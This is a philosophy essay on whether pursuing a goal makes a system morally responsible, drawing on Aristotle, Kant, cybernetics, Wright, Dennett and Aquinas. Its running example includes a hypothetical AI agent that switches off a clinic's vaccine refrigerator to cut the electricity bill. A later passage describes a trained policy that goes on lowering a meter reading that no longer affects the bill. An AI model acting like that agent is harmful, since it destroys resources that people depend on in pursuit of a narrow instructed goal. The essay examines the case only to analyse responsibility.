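# Does Pursuing a Goal Make a System Morally Responsible?

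## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Someone is morally responsible if they are open, in principle, to praise or blame for what they do. Philosophers generally hold that ordinary adults are morally responsible and that very young children and non-human animals are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* attributes this difference to certain powers and capacities that the adults have and the others lack. Philosophers have long disputed which capacities these are. Pursuing goals seems an unlikely candidate, since animals and infants do it too, as do thermostats in a thinner sense. But some software now carries out long tasks for its users, and from the outside its behaviour can look much more like an office worker's than a thermostat's. The question is whether pursuing a goal is enough to make such a system morally responsible.

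### One harm, five causes

Take a clinic that keeps its vaccines in a refrigerator, at between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. Over a weekend the refrigerator warms up and the vaccines spoil. It could have happened in any of these ways:

- The thermostat has the wrong setting. Somebody turned the dial to 15 degrees, and the thermostat holds the cabinet at 15 degrees.
- A dog, trying to get at some food behind the refrigerator, pulls out the plug.
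- A four-year-old unplugs the refrigerator because she needs the socket for a toy.
- A clerk who knows exactly what is inside unplugs it to save money.
- An AI agent (for now, a program that can take a series of actions with tools, such as the clinic's remote-controlled sockets) has instructions to cut the electricity bill. It switches the refrigerator off.

The behaviour in all five cases is goal-directed, meaning that it tends toward a particular outcome and adjusts when something disturbs it. If the refrigerator door is left open, the thermostat starts the compressor. A dog that can't reach the food from the left will try from the right, and a child whose toy stays dark will look for another socket. If the first command to the socket fails, the AI agent sends a second one. The term "goal-directed" applies whether or not a system has a mind, so it covers the thermostat too.

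Yet most people would blame only the clerk. They might scold the child, mainly to teach her something, and they would shut the dog out and turn the dial back. They might also blame someone else for a different act, such as choosing the setting, letting the dog in, leaving the child alone or giving a program control of the sockets.

The clerk and the AI agent are the most instructive pair because they have the same end (a lower bill), use the same means, and cause the clinic to lose the same vaccines. If pursuing that end were what made the clerk blameworthy, the AI agent would be equally blameworthy. Anyone who thinks it isn't needs to explain what else makes her blameworthy. Her knowledge of the refrigerator's contents probably isn't the full explanation, because many people would still hesitate to blame the AI agent if its files included an inventory. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas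 would have pointed to her knowing the end *as* an end, meaning that she understands it as something to seek and sees how the means relate to it. Many recent philosophers point instead to her ability to answer for what she did.

### The thesis, and two others that resemble it

The thesis under test is that goal-directedness is *sufficient* for moral responsibility, meaning that any system whose behaviour is goal-directed is morally responsible for that behaviour. One counterexample would refute this claim, and the thermostat looks like one. A defender could accept that thermostats are open to blame, but few people will want to do that. The defender could instead narrow the meaning of "goal-directed" to exclude the thermostat, the dog and the child. But then the added condition, such as knowledge of consequences or a grasp of reasons, would be what makes a system responsible, and the defender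 would have given up the original thesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes a stronger counterexample to the thesis than a thermostat, a program that learns to play the Atari game *Space Invaders*. Most theorists hold that responsibility requires at least control over what one does and knowledge of what one is doing. (Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, traces a similar pair back at least to Aristotle.) The program goes some way toward meeting both conditions. It adjusts its moves flexibly in pursuit of its aim, which many philosophers consider central to control, and it has information about which moves are available and which of them work. Yet it seems deeply implausible to praise it for saving the Earth's cities from the aliens. One could object that nothing in a video game deserves praise, since the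 cities are fictional. But the loss of the vaccines is real, and the reluctance to blame the program remains. One could also object that the program never met the knowledge condition, which on the usual reading includes knowing the *moral* reasons that bear on an action. That seems right, but it doesn't support the thesis, because knowing moral reasons takes more than pursuing a goal.

The necessity thesis is the different claim that nothing is morally responsible *unless* it is pursuing a goal. A case devised by the philosophers Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas may be a counterexample. Randy promises to pick up some bourbon on his way to the office, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and drives past the shop. He never decided to break the promise, and breaking it served none of his aims, yet he seems to owe an apology. So perhaps people can be responsible for lapses that serve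 no goal. But on one model from cognitive science, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rapid, mostly unnoticed choices direct a person's attention, and those choices depend on estimates of what is worth attending to, given the person's aims. Randy's forgetting would then be closer to goal-directed conduct than it looks, and the necessity thesis may survive. Either way, the sufficiency thesis is unaffected, because even if every responsible agent pursues a goal, the dog pursues one and is not to blame.

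A separate claim is that *some* goal-directed machines could be morally responsible on further grounds, and refuting the sufficiency thesis does not refute it. Adult humans are goal-directed too, and the fact that a thermostat isn't responsible doesn't show that the clerk isn't. Responsibility may require things the game-playing program lacks, such as long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness, or some control over its own aims. If a machine had whichever of these responsibility requires, it would be responsible because it had them, and its pursuit of goals would be at most part of the reason. It is therefore invalid to infer "it is to blame" from "it pursues goals", or "no machine could ever be to blame" from "pursuing goals is not enough".

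### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The word "responsible" is well known for causing confusion. In the 1960s the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joel Feinberg each tried to list its senses. Feinberg found ten or eleven, though Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks four or five would have been enough. One sense is that of a duty. "The practice manager is responsible for the refrigerator" means that looking after it is her job, which can be true even when nothing has gone wrong.

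Three other senses of responsibility concern things that have already happened. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) distinguishes them using the example of a guest who knocks over his host's Ming vase while walking down a hall. If a child shoved him into it, he is *causally* responsible, at least in part, because his movements played a role in the breakage, but he is not to blame. If he wasn't looking where he was going, he is also *morally* responsible, and the host can blame him for his carelessness. He is still not guilty of criminal damage in English law, because a 1971 Act requires the prosecution to show that he intended the damage or realised that he might cause it. *Legal* responsibility is a matter of the penalties and duties that the law attaches to an event, and in this case it is narrower than moral responsibility.

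Legal liability can also extend further than moral responsibility. Under a British statute of 1964, someone who reasonably believed that he was carrying baking powder was guilty of an offence if the powder was a prohibited drug. Duff considers this unjust because it condemns a person who was not at fault. Outside the criminal law, the gap between liability and responsibility can be even wider, and less troubling. An insurer may have to pay for storm damage to a house even though, as Gardner remarks, no one has done anything wrong, since a storm is incapable of wrongdoing. Similarly, a legislature could make the owner of an AI system pay for whatever the system breaks, or conceivably make the system itself liable and give it a fund to pay from. Either rule would settle who bears the cost without showing that the system deserves blame.

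In the clinic, then, all five are causally responsible for the spoiled vaccines, but on the ordinary view only the clerk is morally responsible. Being morally responsible is not quite the same as being blameworthy. If a colleague had assured the clerk that the refrigerator was empty, she would have an excuse, but she would still be the kind of being others can blame when she has no excuse. The dog needs no excuse because nobody could reasonably have demanded better of it.

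### Answerable and accountable

Duff has another example that separates two parts of holding someone responsible. You come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour tells you that he drove into it. You would probably not blame him on the spot, since it might not have been his fault. You would expect him to explain himself, though, and you could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. At this stage he is *answerable*: you can properly ask him to justify what he did by giving the reasons on which he acted. Perhaps he swerved to avoid a small boy who had run into the road, in which case the matter may end there. If he swerved to avoid a snail, he has given a reason, but a poor one. Now he is also *accountable*, meaning that you may properly blame him and expect him to make good the damage. (Duff calls this second part "liability".)

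The clerk, too, can be asked why she pulled the plug. "To save money" is an intelligible answer, but a bad one given what she knew. If she had pulled it because the cable was on fire, she would have been just as answerable, but nobody would have blamed her. It makes no sense to ask the dog such a question. The AI agent is a less clear case, because a program built on a language model will reply if someone types the question in, and it is debatable whether the reply amounts to an answer.

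Philosophers do not agree on these labels. David Shoemaker treats answerability as a separate form of responsibility concerning a person's judgments about what is worth doing. Derk Pereboom uses the word for a kind of responsibility that even sceptics about deserved blame could accept. The distinction between owing an explanation and being open to blame or sanctions is useful whichever labels one uses.

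### Moral agents, moral patients and AI agents

A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons and that moral requirements can bind. The clerk is one, even when she is asleep or somebody shoves her into a vase. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that moral agents have responsibilities and moral patients have rights. His example of patients that are not agents is simple animals that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. The clinic's dog is such an animal. Someone who kicked it for ruining the vaccines would wrong it, although it had wronged nobody. Philosophers usually assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. If they are right, anyone who calls an AI system a moral agent must also accept that people can wrong it. A system that is not a moral agent could still, like the dog, be a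 moral patient.

Computer scientists use "agent" far more loosely. Müller reports that in 2006 James Moor sorted machines into four kinds. Some merely have ethical effects, such as robot jockeys. Some have good behaviour built in, such as a safe autopilot. Others make explicit ethical calculations, for example by estimating how much good an action would do. Full ethical agents, such as an average adult human, make ethical judgments and can reasonably justify them. Only this last kind are moral agents in the demanding sense. Müller thought in 2020 that there might be no machines of this kind, but he was writing before the present generation of AI agents, so we can't assume his view applies to them.

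An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with tools. Calling it an agent doesn't imply that it is a moral agent. The standard textbook model is a loop. The system receives information about the current state of its surroundings, along with a number for how valuable that state is. It then selects an action, which leads to a new state, and the loop starts again. The rule that assigns the values sets the system's goal, and over many rounds the system learns which actions bring the highest total. For the *Space Invaders* player, the programmers set that goal in advance. Agents built on large language models get their goals less directly. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then train it further, rewarding outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly, such as a correctly followed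 instruction or a piece of code that runs. This training produces a general tendency to carry out the tasks that people set, and an instruction in ordinary language supplies the particular task. So nobody at the clinic needed to write an instruction about the refrigerator. Someone typed a request to lower the electricity bill, and the program went through the meter readings, found an appliance that ran day and night, switched it off and checked the meter again. Engineers would call this autonomy, meaning a degree of independence from human control. Müller points out that responsibility requires autonomy in a stronger sense, and a system can have a fair amount of the engineers' kind without raising any question of responsibility.

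## How can a thing without a mind be directed toward an end?

The thermostat counts against the sufficiency thesis only if it really is goal-directed. A defender of the thesis could say that it isn't, and that people who say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a refrigerator cold are speaking loosely, as they do when they say that water seeks its own level. This view is respectable because a future event can't cause a present one. When the clerk pulls out the plug to save money, her thought of the saving comes first and moves her hand. A thermostat has no thoughts, so it is hard to see how a temperature it has yet to reach could explain what it does now. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, calls this the problem of backwards causation, and most accounts of mindless goals are attempts to avoid it.

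### Aristotle and Kant

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle starts from an opponent's view that rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water, not in order to make the corn grow, and that the corn happens to benefit. Perhaps teeth also grow by necessity, the front ones sharp and the molars broad, and it is a coincidence that these shapes suit tearing and grinding. Empedocles had argued that creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived, while others, such as his oxen with human faces, died out.

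Aristotle replies that coincidences are irregular, whereas teeth always or nearly always come up in the right places. He assumes that such things are either coincidences or for an end, and concludes that teeth grow for an end. This argument is weak. He also says that frequent rain in winter is no coincidence, so the same reasoning would show that winter rain falls for an end, but rain was his opponent's example of something that doesn't. The choice between coincidence and purpose also leaves out natural selection, which regularly produces well-fitting teeth from variations nobody aimed at.

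Aristotle's comparison of nature with craft has lasted better. A builder lays the foundations for the sake of the walls and raises the walls for the sake of the roof. Aristotle thinks that if houses grew, they would grow in the same order, and the early steps would still be for the sake of the finished house. Spiders and swallows build this way without inquiry or deliberation, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. Craft can fail, as when a doctor pours out the wrong dose, and a deformed animal is likewise the result of a natural process that failed to reach its end. Some object that nobody has ever seen nature deliberate, but Aristotle answers that "Art does not deliberate" either. He adds that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would turn into ships by nature.

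On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* explains, a living thing has both its end and the impetus toward that end inside it. A thermostat is a harder case. It exists for the sake of an end, as every product of craft does, and a little of the art has even got into the wood, since the device corrects the temperature with nobody standing over it. But its metal has no tendency to form itself into a thermostat. An engineer put the end there. So for Aristotle a plant has an end in its own right and a thermostat has one on loan. (Aquinas, whose example was an arrow and its archer, thought that even the plant's end must come from a mind.)

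Kant was more cautious about plants. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* he holds that we can make sense of an organism only by regarding it as if an idea of the whole had guided its making. But we could never find such an idea in experience, so natural science should not cite it as a cause. As Garson explains, Kant therefore treats purpose in nature as a *regulative* principle and not a *constitutive* one, meaning that it guides research without being part of what the research finds. An anatomist who asks what the kidney is for will probably discover how it works, without having to believe that the kidney has intentions or that anyone designed it. Garson adds that this is only part of Kant's view, since Kant also thought that the way living matter organises itself calls for explanation by ends.

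Oddly, this makes the thermostat an easier case than the plant. The thermostat exists because an engineer had an idea for it, and anyone could ask her about that idea. The purpose is in the engineer's mind, since the thermostat has none.

### Feedback

The modern debate began with work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device that would predict that position. That work led to a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

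Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider things only from the outside. *Behaviour* is any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer could detect. It is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. They admit that "can interpret" is vague but think the examples are clear enough. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose of its own. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands are not moving toward any final position. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to have no purposeful behaviour.

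They keep the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the thing's present state and the goal determines what it does next, so that the gap shrinks. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because it is too quick to be corrected on the way.

Suppose the clinic's refrigerator is set to 5 degrees. Every ten minutes, the controller measures the error (the actual temperature minus 5) and cools the cabinet by half that amount. Someone leaves the door open, and the cabinet warms to 9 degrees.

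| Minutes after the door closes | Temperature (°C) | Error | Cooling over the next ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

(This ignores the heat that leaks through the walls. Many household refrigerators are also cruder, running the compressor at full power above one temperature and stopping it below another.) The present error alone drives the compressor, so no future state has to act on it. A timer that ran the compressor for a fixed period every hour might keep the cabinet at 5 degrees on a quiet day, but it would not run the compressor any longer in response to the open door.

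Feedback doesn't guarantee success. If the cabinet also has a heater, and the controller corrects by two and a half times the error, the temperature goes from 9 degrees to −1, then to 14, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same pattern in a machine that chases a moving light, and compare it with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouth. Feedback also has no bearing on whether the goal is a good one. If the dial is set to 15 degrees, the controller can bring the error down to zero, but the vaccines will spoil.

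The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he notes that a perfectly still object shows "behaviour" on their definition as long as other things are moving around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A refrigerator holds its cabinet at 5 degrees, but it also hums, warms the wall behind it and wears out its compressor. The only reason to call the temperature its goal seems to be that we know what people want from refrigerators.

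A fair reply is that if the hum stops, nothing in the refrigerator acts to restore it, whereas a change in temperature triggers a correction. This would not have satisfied Taylor, who came to think that purpose requires a desire and a belief, even if both are tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, although he had never thought about it. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor with some exasperation in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Falk later took their side in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, arguing that negative feedback explains what purposiveness is and that evolution explains how living things came to have it, though evolution itself has no goal.

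A more damaging objection concerns goals that don't exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that a thing must receive signals from its goal at some point in order to reach it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is plainly waiting for a mouse, but it receives no signals from one and has no final condition to reach. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) gives the similar example of a salmon that swims home to the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. He concludes that feedback alone can't define goal-directedness. Appealing to what the cat would do if a mouse came out doesn't establish that it is waiting for a mouse, because it would also pounce on a vole or a clockwork toy.

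The thermostat suggests a solution. If the dial is set to −60 degrees, an ordinary refrigerator will run its compressor until it burns out, although nothing in the kitchen has ever been that cold. The device compares signals from a thermometer with a setting inside it. Okasha thinks the best hope of finding something common to all goal-directed processes is an inner state that *represents* the goal and helps to bring the process about. Such a representation need not be conscious. The position of a dial would be about the simplest representation possible, and it could be disputed whether it is one at all. If it is, then a thing without a mind can be directed even toward something that doesn't exist.

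### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel kept the cyberneticists' idea but required two signs that a system is directed toward a goal. Its behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His example was human blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys remove more of it, and when someone sweats, the muscles release more into the blood. The refrigerator also shows both signs, since it reaches 5 degrees from 9 or from 20 and cools down again after someone opens the door.

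A marble in a bowl also meets these conditions, as Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. It is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent because it rolls back whenever someone nudges it. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. One could accept that it does, but Nagel himself saw that nearly every process would then count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

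Nagel therefore added the condition that the quantities involved must be independent of each other apart from the way the system is put together. The Watt governor on a steam engine has two weighted arms that swing outward as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the two are linked only by how somebody has assembled the machine. Nagel thought the marble in the bowl was different because the laws of nature alone tie the push on the marble to the pull that brings it back. Bedau replies that the bowl is an arrangement too, since smashing it breaks the link between push and pull, just as disconnecting the governor breaks the link between engine speed and the arms.

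He rejects several similar conditions for having a goal in the same way, by describing pendulums that meet them. A steel pendulum hanging over a magnet has two separate restoring forces, but it has no goal. Neither does a more complex pendulum he imagines, whose length depends on the number of cars crossing the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau suggests that the marble isn't goal-directed because its settling has no *value*. Suppose an animal had a small bowl and marble in its head as an organ of balance. The marble would move exactly as before, but its settling would be good for the animal, so it would be part of a goal-directed system. The beneficiary doesn't need a mind. Water is good for a plant even though the plant can't take an interest in it. A whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to keep going, but is no better off for having it. The thermostat counts as goal-directed because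 it benefits the people who use it. The one at 15 degrees is a problem for Bedau, since it benefits nobody yet seems to regulate as steadily as ever. Perhaps he could answer that such devices normally benefit somebody.

### Goals with a history

Larry Wright looked for the difference in why the behaviour happens. On his formula, a system does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
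2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, finds the same idea earlier in Charles Taylor (no connection with Richard). The idea excludes the marble. Rolling tends to bring the marble to the bottom, but the marble rolls because of gravity and the slope, not because of that tendency. The compressor, by contrast, starts when the cabinet warms because starting then tends to cool the cabinet, which is why an engineer wired it that way. In living things, natural selection can play the engineer's role. Garson describes the result as a cycle in which something has an effect that helps it persist or produce more of its kind. Cats, for example, have curved claws today because such claws caught mice in the past.

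Reinforcement learning gives software a history of this sort. A *policy* is the rule by which a program selects an action in each situation, and training alters the policy according to the rewards that its actions earn. Imagine a very simple program that controls a socket. When it detects an appliance running at night, it switches it off with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it on, and *p* starts at 0.5. If switching off lowers the bill, the program receives a reward, and each reward moves *p* a tenth of the remaining way toward 1:

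new *p* = *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

Leaving the appliance on brings no reward and doesn't change *p*. So *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.595, and after forty rewards it is above 0.99. The program now switches appliances off at night because doing so lowered the bill. It meets both of Wright's conditions without ever needing to think about money. Real training methods are far more elaborate, but they also make an action more likely because of what it led to.

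It is less clear which end such a program has. Switching off lowers the meter reading, which lowers the bill, which produces the reward, and the formula fits each equally well. Wright discussed a similar case in nature, freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. He thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, and he called the constant light their goal and the oxygen the function of the behaviour. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he agrees that a behaviour can track one thing and exist because of another that usually accompanies it. The same can be true of a trained policy. If low readings and low bills always went together in training, the program may keep lowering the reading in a building with a faulty meter, even though the bill doesn't change.

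The clinic's AI agent got its goal from a typed request, and nobody had ever rewarded it for cutting this particular clinic's bill. Researchers have begun to measure how steadily such systems pursue the goals they are given.

Critics of Wright object that his formula leaves out goals that nothing could bring about. A man trying to build a perpetual-motion machine is pursuing a goal, yet nothing he does tends to produce one. The formula is therefore probably too narrow to define all purpose, but the sufficiency thesis still faces a problem if even a few mindless things satisfy it. Other philosophers object to the formula's appeal to the past. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in the way an organism's activity keeps the organism going now, regardless of its ancestors' history. Their account would presumably exclude the thermostat, which lasts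 just as long unplugged, but it would not obviously exclude very simple animals.

Biologists also needed a scientifically respectable notion of goals, so that they could say what a salmon's journey is for without suggesting that evolution follows a plan. Colin Pittendrigh coined the word *teleonomy* in 1958, and Ernst Mayr later defined it. A process is teleonomic if it is controlled by an internal program, meaning "coded or prearranged information" that leads the process toward an end. Since the program exists before the process starts, the future end does not have to cause the process. Mayr accepted that feedback often makes such a process more precise, but he did not think feedback was what made it goal-directed. He was also willing to count the workings of a clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had expressly ruled out, so his definition should also cover a thermostat.

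Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is also programmed in this sense but doesn't seem to have a goal. Okasha worries that the genetic "program" is at best a metaphor, because genes don't work like a fixed list of instructions, and what they do often depends on the conditions around them. Software is literally a program, but this may not explain much about a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote as instructions.

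### The observer's part

Daniel Dennett would say that much of this searching is unnecessary. Taking the *intentional stance* toward something means predicting what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As Okasha reports the view, there is no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them, and the question is whether the stance is useful. For the thermostat, it works but adds little. "It wants 5 degrees and believes it is at 9, so it will start the compressor" is a correct prediction, but the wiring diagram gives the same one. The stance is more useful for the AI agent. Nobody could work out its next move from billions of numbers, but anyone who knows that it is trying to cut the bill, and that its first command to the socket failed, can guess that it will send another.

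The stance can also mislead us about how an animal works. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Okasha cites experiments in which the spider turned out to be following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. But it seems to study the ground before it sets off, so an observer could conclude that it had planned a route and look no further.

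Okasha takes the worry further than Dennett does. A growing embryo, a migrating bird and a thermometer have little in common internally. People are prone from early childhood to see purposes where there are none, so perhaps these cases are united only by seeming to us as if someone were aiming at something. Bedau thinks this can't be right, at least if it means that a goal depends on somebody's interest in it. There are surely living things that nobody has discovered yet, and being undiscovered doesn't stop them from having goals.

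None of this saves the sufficiency thesis. Anyone who thinks that goals exist in nature independently of observers must accept that at least some mindless things have them, whether plants, torpedoes or trained policies. If goals depend partly on the observer, as Kant and Okasha suggest in their different ways, then "goal-directed" in the thesis could mean *looks* goal-directed, which would include the thermostat. It could instead mean having a goal in mind, with the desire and belief that Richard Taylor required. That reading is sensible and excludes the thermostat, but it adds a condition, and the defender would then have to show that having a goal in mind is enough for blame. Mayr thought that this kind of purpose is common among mammals and birds, and the dog that pulled out the plug very probably had the food in mind.

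## What did Aquinas mean by knowing an end as an end?

Hardly anyone would blame the dog for the spoiled vaccines, even if it had the food in mind. If that reaction is right, blame requires more than having a goal in mind. Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, thought that a dog knows its food but doesn't know it *as an end*. He explains this mainly in the *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook divided into articles. Each article answers a yes-or-no question and replies to objections, and some of his best points are in the replies.

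### The arrow and the archer

In *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end?*, Aquinas first argues that every agent acts for an end. He uses "agent" for anything that brings about a change, including a fire. If a fire tended no more toward heating than toward cooling, there would be no reason for it to do one rather than the other. Since it heats, it must tend toward heating, and Aquinas holds that whatever an agent tends toward in this way has the nature of an end. He calls the built-in tendency of things without reason a *natural appetite*, and its human counterpart the will, or *rational appetite*.

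This makes ends very cheap, since even the marble in the bowl has one. But Aquinas doesn't try to get responsibility out of acting for an end. For that he relies on a difference among the things that do it, which is whether they direct themselves. An arrow flies toward a target because an archer aims it there, whereas a human being can move herself toward an end. (This also gives him a simple answer to the problem of backwards causation. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the group of articles to which this one belongs, he says that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention. With the arrow, the intention is the archer's.)

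Aquinas groups animals with the arrow rather than with humans, even though a dog sees its food and walks over to it without anyone aiming it. He grants that animals perceive what they are after and that arrows perceive nothing. But an animal doesn't know what an end is, he says, so it can't order anything toward an end, and something else has to do the ordering. He adds that all of non-rational nature is related to God as an instrument to a principal agent, meaning that it acts only as God moves it.

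People can be in the arrow's position as well. Aquinas remarks that someone who acts at another's command need not know the end. Suppose the practice manager tells a cleaner to unplug whatever is in socket four and doesn't say why. The cleaner knows what he is doing, but saving money is the manager's end and not his. (An AI agent working on a typed request may also look like an instrument, though its principal agents would be people.)

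### Two ways of knowing an end

Aquinas gives his fullest account of this knowledge in *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?*. He calls an act *voluntary* if its source is inside the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. Hoffmann and Michon (2017) illustrate this with stones and lions in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*. In medieval physics, a falling stone has the source of its motion inside it and a stone thrown upward does not, but neither knows anything. A lion that sees a deer recognises it as prey, so its chase meets both conditions, and Aquinas accepts that animals act voluntarily to a limited extent.

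Aquinas distinguishes two kinds of knowledge of an end. An agent with *imperfect* knowledge only apprehends the thing it seeks. An agent with *perfect* knowledge also knows that thing "under the aspect of end" and knows how the means relate to it. In *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, De Haan (2019) treats apprehending the thing, knowing it as an end, and knowing how the means relate to it as three separate conditions, and says that non-human animals meet only the first.

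Aquinas doesn't explain what it is to know something under the aspect of end, and he gives no example. On a plausible reading, the food simply attracts the dog, while the clerk thinks of the saving as her purpose in pulling out the plug. She can therefore think of other things as purposes too, such as keeping the vaccines usable, and ask which matters more. When two things attract a dog at once, it goes to whichever attracts it more strongly, without comparing them as purposes.

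It is harder to deny that the dog knows about means, because it tries the right when it can't reach the food from the left. Aquinas would probably say that it responds to each obstacle without knowing that going round is a *way of* getting the food. De Haan makes a similar point in modern terms, saying that an animal can learn that an action and a result go together without understanding how one serves the other. Some people who study animals would disagree.

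### From knowledge to blame

Aquinas then gets from perfect knowledge to praise and blame in four steps:

1. An agent with perfect knowledge of an end can deliberate about the end and about the means to it.
2. An agent that deliberates can "be moved, or not, to gain that end". While reason is deliberating it is open to opposite conclusions, so the will can incline to either.
3. An agent whose will can incline either way is master of its acts.
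4. Acts of this kind are perfectly voluntary, and they are the ones that earn praise and blame.

An animal fails to take even the first step. It perceives the thing it wants and goes for it at once. The result is a scale with three grades:

| | Knowledge of the end | Movement toward the end | Kind of act | Praise or blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, stone, fire | None | By natural inclination or a push from outside | Not voluntary | No |
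| Dog, sheep | Imperfect | At once | Imperfectly voluntary | No |
| Adult human being | Perfect | After deliberation, which may go either way | Perfectly voluntary | Yes |

Aquinas cites Aristotle for the view that children and animals can both act voluntarily. The four-year-old who unplugged the refrigerator would therefore have acted voluntarily, but not in the way that makes someone blameworthy.

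Not everything an adult does is in the top grade either. A man deep in thought may stroke his beard without noticing. Aquinas calls this an *act of a man* but not a *human act*, because it doesn't come from deliberation. The man has perfect knowledge of many ends, but he isn't using it. So the scale ranks acts, and the same person can be at different points on it within a minute.

### The hound at the crossroads

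The hardest case for this scheme is an old story about a hound, which Aquinas discusses in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*. The hound is following a stag and reaches a point where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at two of them, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads, didn't take the first two, and so must have taken the third. If a hound can do that, it is hard to see why it couldn't deliberate.

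Aquinas replies by comparing the hound to an arrow and a clock. An arrow goes straight to the target as if it could reason and steer itself, and a clock's movements are so orderly that somebody must have thought them out. The archer and the clockmaker did the reasoning. In the same way, he says, the order in the hound's behaviour comes from God, who gave hounds their nature.

Part of this reply doesn't depend on the theology. Clever behavior doesn't prove that a thing is reasoning, because the order in its behavior may come from whatever shaped it, whether that was a clockmaker, natural selection or training. But being shaped by something else doesn't rule out reasoning. The clerk's parents and teachers shaped her, as did God if Aquinas is right, and she can still draw a conclusion for herself.

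So Aquinas needs independent evidence that the hound doesn't reason or choose, and he offers only the claim that animals of one nature "invariably act in the same way". That claim is weak, because dogs differ from one another and a single dog changes its ways as it learns. De Haan objects that Aquinas relies too much on the example of a sheep fleeing a wolf, which is a mere reaction, and neglects the wolf, which picks out its prey and hunts in a coordinated pack. He also finds the reply about the hound inadequate, although he suspects that learned associations will explain such feats better than reasoning does. But variety wouldn't prove that an animal chooses, since the results of a roulette wheel, which chooses nothing, vary more than any dog's behaviour.

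### Judging one's own judgment

Aquinas has a better test in *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, from his *Disputed Questions on Truth*. Unless something gets in the way, action follows desire, and desire follows a judgment about what is good to do here and now. Aquinas says that someone may know that fornication is bad in general and still judge that this particular act is good for him at the moment. An agent therefore controls its actions only if it controls its judgments. It controls its judgments only if it can judge them, which requires reflecting on them and examining their grounds. Only reason can do this, so he concludes that the whole root of freedom is in reason.

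Aquinas allows animals a "conditional freedom". A dog can bark or keep quiet, depending on how it judges the situation, but it cannot choose how it judges. A sheep that sees a wolf can only judge that it must flee.

One objection in this article is that people coax animals with rewards and frighten them with threats, as they do with one another, which seems to treat animals as free. Aquinas answers that after a few blows an animal comes to see something as an enemy, and its fear then makes it obey. Its judgment has changed, but it hasn't examined that judgment. The rewards that trained the program to switch off appliances worked in a broadly similar way. Another objection is that the Old Testament prescribes punishment for an ox that gores someone. Aquinas answers that killing the ox punishes its owner, who loses his property, rather than any sin by the ox. It may also frighten or instruct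 other people.

The clerk may have first thought that unplugging the refrigerator would save money. She could then have asked herself whether that was a good enough reason, given what was inside. If she still pulled the plug, she acted on a reason she could have rejected. This is probably why it makes sense to ask her for her reason but pointless to ask the dog.

### The power to refuse an end

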